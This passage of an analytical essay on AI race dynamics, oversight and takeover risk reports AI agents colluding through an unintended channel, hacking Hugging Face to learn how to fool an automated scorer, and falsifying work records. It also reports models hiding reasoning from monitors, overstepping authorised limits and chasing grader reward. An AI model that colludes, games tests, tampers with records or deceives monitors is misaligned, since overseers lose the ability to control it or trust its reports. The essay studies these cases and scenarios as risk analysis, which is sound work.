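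*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives outsiders a partial view of the company's progress. It reports internal figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki accepts that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands.

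Comparing companies this way would still be difficult. They test on different data, and perplexity misses improvements made after the first stage of training, such as step-by-step reasoning, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* points out. For now, the evidence supports a close race between the leading American companies in the products they sell, but it can't show whether the race is equally close among their unreleased systems.

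### Is AI speeding up its own development?

A lead is more likely to grow if AI does much of the research and the leader has better AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development AI does, using a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI either led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

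The rise is probably too steep for small measurement errors to explain. But Anthropic built the index itself from internal messages and other work records, and Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while progress speeds up only a little, because people may take just as long over the rest. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the slowest step as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

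In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their basic model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same ability. By one simple measure, algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

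Better methods affect the search for still better ones in two ways. They can make the next discovery easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the search. The acceleration sustains itself if

a + b × c > 1.

Here a is the percentage change in the pace of discovery when existing methods become 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI. A 1% gain in efficiency raises AI's capabilities by b%, and a 1% gain in capabilities raises the pace of discovery by c%. As an invented example, if a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.6, then a + bc is 0.7, and the growth rate falls as methods improve. If AI became much more useful to researchers and c rose to 1.4, a + bc would be 1.1 and growth would speed up.

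Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% would multiply productivity by about 2.4, compared with about 4 for gains of 15%. So the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet, but Cunningham and colleagues find that it is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. Even then, shortages of human judgement, chips for experiments or good data could weaken it again.

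OpenAI's account is broadly consistent with this. OpenAI says its progress on perplexity accelerated steeply in 2026, mainly because of long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly because of automation. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a rush of basic advances in training as soon as 2027, though his company is trying to make this happen.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration wouldn't necessarily produce one winner, because every company with similar AI would speed up. The best closed models have averaged eight points more on the index than the best open ones since January. At the estimated 9% a point, that lead would make research roughly twice as productive, so a laboratory that had to rely on open models would find it hard to keep up. Anthropic and OpenAI are level on the index, so neither would have such an advantage over the other unless it had a much better model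 that it hadn't released.

Waiting for AL5 before worrying would also be a mistake. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluation group METR objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation. The criticism concerned Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but it seems more relevant now that Claude leads a quarter of the work.

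### Has competition weakened oversight?

The best evidence that the race has weakened safety commitments is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. The top model has usually lost its place within a couple of months, so Anthropic could be without such a lead most of the time.

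Yet both leading companies later paused some of their work, so a company in a close race can evidently stop for a while. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI stopped part of its training after finding that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios, that pause lasted two weeks. Anthropic said in August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, and a spokesperson told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model so that it could improve security. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

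These pauses were fairly small sacrifices, however. Two weeks is short even compared with the seven weeks a typical model spends on top. The committee in *AI 2027* had to consider shelving its best model for much longer, with a foreign rival two months behind. The real companies also acted after something had gone wrong, in OpenAI's case after an attack on another company, while the fictional committee had only circumstantial evidence. So the pauses are good evidence that companies will accept a small sacrifice after a clear incident, but weak evidence about what they would do if the warning were ambiguous and they had much more to lose.

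OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have fixed the earlier model's problem in that time. But Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks the new model is very intelligent but "pretty misaligned", because it pursues what an automated grader would reward and often goes beyond what the user asked for. This is one commentator's judgement, based largely on users' reports, and he wasn't comparing the two models. Still, it suggests that a developer can hold back one model for safety and then release another with similar faults.

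Releases didn't slow much either. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta launched 12 models between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 over the year to that point, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). Many of these were small or specialised, and frequent releases can still be properly tested. Earlier, in August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) had compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He added that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

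In June Anthropic called for a verifiable global way to slow or temporarily pause development. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a wider slowdown in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies could pace themselves, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred to rely on independent evaluators. President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. In November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

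These statements suggest that the two leading companies both feel the pressure the scenarios describe and would like someone to remove it from everyone at once. That fits the February policy change, which made Anthropic's willingness to stop depend on how close its competitors were. The statements could also be self-serving, since a slowdown suits whoever is ahead when it begins, but this seems less plausible because the companies are about level and it is hard to say which would gain. If both feel this pressure, their good intentions may have little effect until they have an agreement that lets them check each other's compliance.

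Oversight inside the companies has grown in some ways. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks largely by themselves) doing research and engineering at any one time. The company said that an automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked over 20,000 that month, about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious. Human oversight at this scale therefore depends almost entirely on AI choosing the right records for people to review.

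Anthropic also disclosed that, in a sample week in July, safety received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power used for research carried out by AI. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that these figures are conservative, because work that helped safety and capability equally counted as capability. The fictional OpenBrain's 3% is a share of all its computing power, including what it used for purposes other than research. Nobody knows what share would be enough. Without figures from earlier years or other companies, it is also impossible to tell whether competition has reduced Anthropic's share.

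Some staff think the race has affected decisions. Researchers and other employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. The employees were anonymous, and those most worried may have been the most willing to talk, but they also knew things about the unreleased models that outsiders didn't.

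No one can observe how the same companies would have acted without competitors, so the record can't show how much of this was due to competition. A lone developer would also have been tempted to sell its models, and might have published less about their faults. Competition for public trust may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic's decision to publish figures on its agents. The evidence supports the narrower claim that competition makes companies reluctant to promise long pauses on their own.

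### Can many agents act together without permission?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

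The hundreds of agents involved were trying to pass a test, not to gain power. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete within the rules, so agents that got one looked for ways to cheat. They came to believe that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them if they had broken the rules. A general way to fool the scorer would help all of them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Their break-in at another company shows that a group of AIs can do serious harm without seeking power.

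The agents organised themselves quickly. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 had joined and sent over a thousand messages, and by 13 July the total was more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others passed work further down, and of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received tasks traceable to the coordinator. The agents developed shared signals for claiming work or telling others to stop, but coordination sometimes broke down into confusion and conflict.

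Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. This is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, because the recruits often had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that were close to the end of their allotted work, and told some of them that they couldn't pass anyway because they had already seen forbidden answers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active in the main period joined the attack, even though they knew it was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

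The agents also tried to hide what they were doing, though as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, they were hiding it from the scorer and not from people. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their work, and about 7% of the records contained false entries. All the false entries the investigators found were small tests. The agents made no apparent effort to disguise their private reasoning, so the investigators could learn a lot about their motives. That may change, since Mills' sources said that the most advanced unreleased models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a cover story to satisfy human monitors.

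The incident bears on a doubt about *AI 2027*, whether hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI could act as one. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They shared a plan, divided the work and reached some results that, according to Wijk and colleagues, even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They coordinated after finding a channel that nobody had meant to give them. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain regains control partly by closing the channel its AIs use, and the July incident suggests that finding every channel could be difficult.

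But the group was fragile. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators of the attack the investigators identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The lack of useful results also discouraged the remaining agents. Agent-4 plans for its own survival and its successor's goals, but nothing in the findings suggests that the July agents had a comparable plan. They had come together over a particular problem that each faced in roughly the same form.

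That also limits what the incident can show about deals between rival AIs. The agents came from one company, had similar training and mostly had the same goal, so they had little to bargain over. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, and one researcher thought this might explain some of the behaviour. AIs from competing companies, with different goals and reasons to distrust each other, would have to solve the problems of proof and commitment that Agent-4 and Deep-2 face in Veld's scenario. No public incident has yet tested whether they could.

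The investigation had weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read about 1,300 records, many of them enormous. The model made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They also agreed with OpenAI to leave out several questions, including how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

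Before the report came out, METR had called for fuller investigations of all of these. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that such an investigation could take weeks or months. It would have to establish whether particular training runs had rewarded the misconduct and whether the developer's remedy would remove the cause. If the cause was an unusual test full of impossible tasks, better tests might prevent most of the misconduct. If agents learn to help each other cheat because ordinary training rewards it, the same tendency could appear wherever companies use many copies of one model, including in the research that builds the next one.

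## Whether the two risks are stages of one process

In most of the scenarios above, a race or a slow loss of oversight comes before somebody takes power. That order alone doesn't show that racing or lost oversight causes the takeover. The table answers the four questions from the first section for seven scenarios, including the race ending of *AI 2027* and Veld's story about near-equal companies, both from the AI Futures Project. Some answers are judgements, particularly on whether a takeover would have happened anyway, because most authors don't discuss it.

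| Scenario | What the first stage contributes | Who ends up with power | Would a takeover have happened anyway? | Would the first stage be a catastrophe by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A reason to ignore an uncertain warning, and later to give AI control of weapons | Misaligned AIs, through a successor they design together | Quite possibly, but later, since a lone developer could train the same flaw | No, unless it led to a major war |
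| Veld's near-equal companies | Governments that shelter a rogue AI because they fear a rival more | Three AIs with one enforcer, one of them loyal to the United States | Unclear | No, though it comes close to a world war |
| One country or company outgrows the rest | Time for a lead to compound | The front-runner, or its AI | Perhaps, since growth does most of the work | No |
| A seizure after gradual disempowerment | Fewer soldiers, workers and officials who can refuse | An AI, a ruler or a company | Less likely, because more people could resist | Yes, once people can't reverse it |
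| Christiano's sudden failure | Dependence on AI systems whose aims nobody can check | Many AIs, and perhaps one later | Less likely if people still understood the systems | Yes, if the slow decline ran its course |
| Kasirzadeh's collapse | Institutions too weak to absorb a shock | Nobody | No seizure occurs | Yes, once the collapse is permanent |
| Kastner's chief executive | A cover story for secrecy, then a merger of all the companies | One man | Perhaps, since a monopoly would suit him too | No |

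Fear of a rival matters most in *AI 2027* and Veld's story, because it changes what officials decide. It matters much less when one country outgrows the rest, because the leader's output would compound whether or not anyone saw a race. A race might still persuade the leader's government to stop selling technology abroad.

The last column affects how to add up the risks. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that people gradually and permanently lose their influence, and a 20% chance that one AI or group seizes power. If half of those seizures would follow such a loss, there is a 10% chance of both disasters and a 35% chance of at least one. Simply adding the two risks would give 45%, which is too high because it counts the 10% twice.

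### Three claims about the connection

Calling the two risks stages of one process could mean that both can occur in the same history, that the first stage makes a takeover more likely, or that most takeovers would come after a first stage. The claim that both can occur in the same history is fairly safe, since a balance between several powers is not guaranteed to last. The other two claims are harder to establish, and either can be true without the other.

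Some invented numbers show how. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an early takeover, before any multipolar period, and an 80% chance that a multipolar period begins. Suppose also that 30% of multipolar periods end in a seizure. The chance of a seizure at some point is then

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44.

In this example, the multipolar period accounts for 24 of those 44 percentage points, or more than half the risk of a seizure. Yet learning that the period has begun lowers the estimated risk from 44% to 30%, because an early takeover is no longer possible.

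If the two accounts were strict alternatives, a multipolar period would never end in a seizure, and the correlation between a multipolar period and a seizure would be −1. With the numbers above, it is about −0.56, so two-stage scenarios weaken the negative correlation considerably but don't remove it.

With other numbers the correlation can become positive. Suppose there is a 40% chance that nobody builds transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. There is a 10% chance of an early takeover and a 50% chance of a multipolar period, and 40% of multipolar periods end in a seizure. The total is

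0.10 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.30.

Learning that the multipolar period has begun now raises the chance of a seizure from 30% to 40%.

However, that increase comes entirely from learning that transformative AI has arrived. It arrives in 60% of possible histories, and a takeover happens in half of those. Someone who already knew that it had arrived would start with an estimate of 50% and lower it to 40% on learning that nobody had taken over early.

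The start of a multipolar period should raise the estimated probability of a seizure only if seizures are more common in histories with such a period than in histories without one. In the first example, every history without a multipolar period has an early takeover, so the start of the period can't raise the estimate, however common later seizures are. In the second example, seizures occur in 40% of histories with a multipolar period and 20% of histories without one, so the start of the period does raise the estimate.

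We would learn more about racing from the second example if the 40% were the chance of a treaty under which governments developed transformative AI together and nobody seized power. The start of an open race would then be bad news even for someone who was sure that transformative AI was coming. So whether racing and seizure go together depends largely on how much chance people give to a safe alternative to both. Someone who gives such a treaty a 2% chance will see a close race mainly as a sign that nobody has won yet.

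This arithmetic shows what people should expect, but not what causes a seizure. Suppose that in the first example a verified slowdown would have cut the share of multipolar periods that end in a seizure from 30% to 10%. Racing would then be responsible for 16 of the 44 percentage points, even though the estimate fell when the multipolar period began. Similarly, reaching hospital is good news for someone having a heart attack, but he could still die from an infection he catches there.

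### What the later risk depends on

Carlsmith gives reasons the risk could rise or fall during a multipolar period. Like Christiano, he thinks a misaligned AI might behave well until other AIs had disrupted society enough to make seizing power worth the risk. People might also have to share power with a misaligned AI they can't remove. Carlsmith doubts this arrangement would be stable, since the AI would still want more power and keep getting chances to take it.

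On the other hand, people learn from failures they manage to contain. They may recall products, change the law or sign international agreements, and a frightening enough accident could lead to a ban that had seemed impossible. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States, though Carlsmith thinks this may have done more harm than good. An early takeover would leave no time for people to learn and respond in these ways.

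A few years without warning signs wouldn't show that the lessons had worked, though. Carlsmith expects fewer warnings as AIs become more capable, because they get better at predicting which attempts people will catch. The remaining risk could therefore be highest when people are catching the fewest attempts. Someone who has watched a multipolar period go smoothly for five years should probably lower their estimate of the risk by less than they would like.

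### Is a long chain of events too unlikely?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that two-stage scenarios need too many things to go wrong in turn. If a scenario has four links, and each has a 60% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has a probability of

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13.

So a story can seem plausible at every step and still be unlikely overall.

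Carlsmith used this method in 2021 for an argument with six premises. He gave a 65% chance that developers would be able to build sufficiently capable AI by 2070, an 80% chance that they would then have strong incentives to build it, and a 40% chance that making it safe would be much harder than making an unsafe version that still looked attractive. Multiplying these three gives about 21%, and the other three premises lowered his estimate of an existential catastrophe to about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%. He calls such estimates lower bounds, because a catastrophe could still happen if one of the premises were false.

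A forecast by the statistician Nate Silver is a well-known case of this method going wrong. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to get through six stages to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. A low estimate in August may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. But a candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chances in the next two should rise.

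The links in a two-stage scenario could depend on each other similarly. In *AI 2027*, for example, a government that let a company ignore a serious warning would probably also be careless about letting AI control weapons. Suppose governments have an even chance of being good or bad at controlling AI, and each of four links has a 90% chance of holding if they are bad at it and a 30% chance if they are good. Each link then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying four of those gives 13%. But the chance that all four hold is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.3⁴, which is about 33%. The 13% figure is right only if each 60% already takes the earlier links into account, which is hard to do for events nobody has seen.

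### When many routes don't help

The usual reply to the sceptic is that many routes could lead to a takeover. If there are five independent routes and each has a 13% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%. Showing that Kastner's coup is unlikely doesn't show that an AI couldn't take over by some other route.

This reply can go wrong in the opposite way from Silver's estimate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that anyone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes and adds the results will reach a very large total. If five routes that can't occur together each have a true probability of 5%, the total is 25%, but someone who guessed 13% for each would get 65%. People seldom write such sums down, and the post suggests the error is more often hidden in a remark that the case for something "is disjunctive".

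The reply also fails if the routes share links. Suppose five routes have four links each, every link has a 60% chance of holding, and only the fourth link differs between routes. The chance that at least one route succeeds is then about 21%, and adding more routes could not raise it above 22%, the chance that all three shared links hold. The scenarios in the table share at least two important links. AI has to become capable enough to do without most of the people who could resist, and people have to fail to regain control in time. If AI continued to need human engineers and soldiers for decades, most of the routes would become much less likely at once.

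Sometimes only one route matters. Jeff Kaufman, replying to *The multiple stage fallacy*, defended his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. He had left out alternative routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. Some of the chains here, such as Kasirzadeh's, end in a catastrophe without a seizure of power.

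Sceptics are right to distrust any single detailed scenario, even the most vivid one. Having several scenarios raises the total probability, but much less than proportionally.

### Published estimates

Few published probabilities distinguish these histories. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post about how advanced AI could upset the balance between nations, gives a 58% chance of existential catastrophe, 25% for a multipolar outcome and 17% for a unipolar one. The figures come from its author's own judgement. The author gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries to make one nation dominant and a one-third chance that it tries for a multipolar outcome. An attempt at dominance avoids catastrophe a quarter of the time, and an attempt at a multipolar outcome avoids it three-quarters of the time. This gives:

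- unipolar outcome without catastrophe: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17%;
- multipolar outcome without catastrophe: 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25%;
- existential catastrophe: the remaining 7/12, or about 58%.

Attempts at dominance account for 50 of the 58 percentage points. The author expects them to end badly so often because the leading project would cut corners on safety and might misuse what it built.

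The post counts an outcome as multipolar only if no nation gains a decisive strategic advantage before the end of the century. A balance that lasted ten years and then broke down would therefore count as a unipolar outcome or a catastrophe. In reply to a reader, the author said that the likeliest outcome is an AI takeover, which would happen while governments were still competing for the lead or unable to agree on joint action. Much of the estimated 58% chance of catastrophe therefore seems to come from cases where a race is the first stage and an AI takeover is the second. But on the same figures, learning that the leading project had decided to aim for a multipolar outcome should lower the chance of catastrophe to 25%. The same estimates can therefore make a multipolar world look much safer even though most of the danger comes from competition.

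An older survey shows how the choice of categories can hide two-stage histories. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent the questionnaire for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents were to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios was responsible:

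- a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world;
- several influence-seeking AIs that fail catastrophically, as in Christiano's post;
- the pursuit of easily measured goals, also from Christiano's post;
- a war made worse by AI;
- deliberate misuse.

The median answers for these scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Researchers disagreed strongly, and for every scenario at least one gave 70% or more. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. These figures show what specialists thought six years ago, before any of the AI Futures Project's scenarios existed, and they don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. About 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI scenario since entering the field. Clarke and his colleagues suggest this may be because other scenarios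 had come to seem more likely to happen first.

Under the questionnaire's instructions, the scenario about easily measured goals excluded any case in which a single hostile AI or a group of influence-seeking AIs also caused a catastrophe. A slow decline that ended in a takeover therefore counted only as a takeover. In reply to a comment, Schuett later acknowledged problems with treating the scenarios as mutually exclusive. The survey can't show how many researchers expected a slow decline to help bring about a takeover, which is the most relevant figure here.

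### Where remedies conflict

If the two risks can be stages of one process, a government has to consider how a remedy for one stage affects the other. Putting all advanced AI development into a single project would end the race, and managers could no longer say that a rival was two months behind. But it would also create a single target for a takeover, as the merger does in Kastner's story. Spreading AI among many developers would avoid creating that target but would leave every developer with competitors to race against.

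Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend only measures that make it more likely that many AIs survive, and they tell readers who think a single winner would be safer to reverse each recommendation. That advice would work if the world had to choose only once. But if the two risks are stages of one process, keeping several AIs in contention also prolongs the competition between their developers, so the same measure could help in one decade and do harm in the next.

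*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that a government can't easily prepare for both dominance and a lasting balance. Dominance requires secrecy, speed, military research and a very aggressive foreign policy, while a lasting balance requires inspections, openness and trust. A secret project would destroy the trust that an agreement depends on. The post also notes that secrecy favours countries willing to restrict their own researchers' movements and communications, so the government with the least respect for personal freedom could win a secret race to dominate.

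The post includes one way to centralise development without giving one country control. The nuclear powers would move all their most advanced AI work into a single complex of data centres and inspect each other to check that nobody was secretly building a rival. This looks better than a national monopoly, because no government could use the project against the others without their noticing. But a hidden loyalty in the shared AI would affect all the members at once, and none of them would have an independent system good enough to find it.

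Spreading AI widely can also strengthen the closed AI companies that it might have weakened. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen in "Decentralised Mayhem", one of its five scenarios. An American company lets anyone download a powerful model in late 2027, after adding protection against misuse. Within months, a group of researchers removes the protection without making the model less capable. Hackers then use the model against shops, delivery networks and local governments, and nobody can recall the copies. By mid-2028, the United States, the European Union and China have banned the open release of the largest models, and small firms are paying closed AI companies to defend them.

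In another of their stories, governments make the opposite choice. A series of deepfake crises in 2027 pushes the United States towards restricting open models, investors demand closed systems, and a few firms take over the market. In one ending, "Silicon Blackmail", those firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. The stories suggest that "open" and "closed" are poor categories for policy, and that it would be better to decide on openness separately for each ability, as Davidson and colleagues propose. Because the stories are invented, they can't show how often either remedy would fail.

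A safeguard against a later seizure could also provoke an earlier one. In the discussion of his scenario on the AI Futures Project blog, Veld explained that without a deal his two misaligned AIs would have attacked immediately with drones and biological weapons, because their odds were poor but they expected them to get worse. If governments announced in January that inspectors would be able to shut down any AI in the world from June, a misaligned AI would have five months to act. Governments could reduce this danger by first cutting off AI access to weapons and biological laboratories, then announcing the rest of the plan.

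### Measures that help at both stages

Kokotajlo and his colleague Larsen present the slowdown they called for in July 2026 as a remedy for both kinds of risk. They told Axios that superintelligence should take many years to arrive, perhaps a decade, instead of one. They argue in their essay that this would help with loss of control and job losses, give governments time to make policy, and make power less likely to end up concentrated in a few companies or countries. Without a deal between all the major powers, though, the most careful developers would slow down and let the least careful take the lead.

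A slowdown also leaves more time for a seizure of power to happen. If the chance of a seizure is 4% a year, the total chance is about 18% over five years and 34% over ten. Stretching the dangerous period from five years to ten reduces the total only if it cuts the yearly risk to about 2% or less. That seems achievable if AI stays weaker for most of that time and researchers use the extra years well. But a limit on new models wouldn't stop companies and armies from replacing people with the models they already had, so the slow loss of human influence could continue during the slowdown.

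Independent inspection has fewer drawbacks. During a race, inspectors who can test unreleased models could assure each developer that its competitors aren't skipping safety work, which would make it easier for all of them to hold back. Later, the same inspectors could look for hidden loyalties or notice that one company was pulling far ahead. They would need AI good enough to examine the strongest models, and jobs that don't depend on the companies they inspect.

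Keeping some human soldiers, grid engineers and civil servants would also help at both stages, but a country that did this alone might fall behind its rivals. Limits on automated forces would probably have to be part of an arms-control agreement, and governments would accept them more easily before building those forces than after.

If governments centralise development, they can still divide control of the project. For instance, a joint project could require several countries to approve any change to a model's instructions, and each country could keep its own auditors and a separately trained AI to check the shared one. Decisions would take longer, but that matters less once there is no race.

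The body that enforces a slowdown needs similar limits. An inspectorate that could stop a training run but had no powerful AI or large data centres of its own would be much less useful than Veld's Consensus-1 to anyone who wanted to take over the world.
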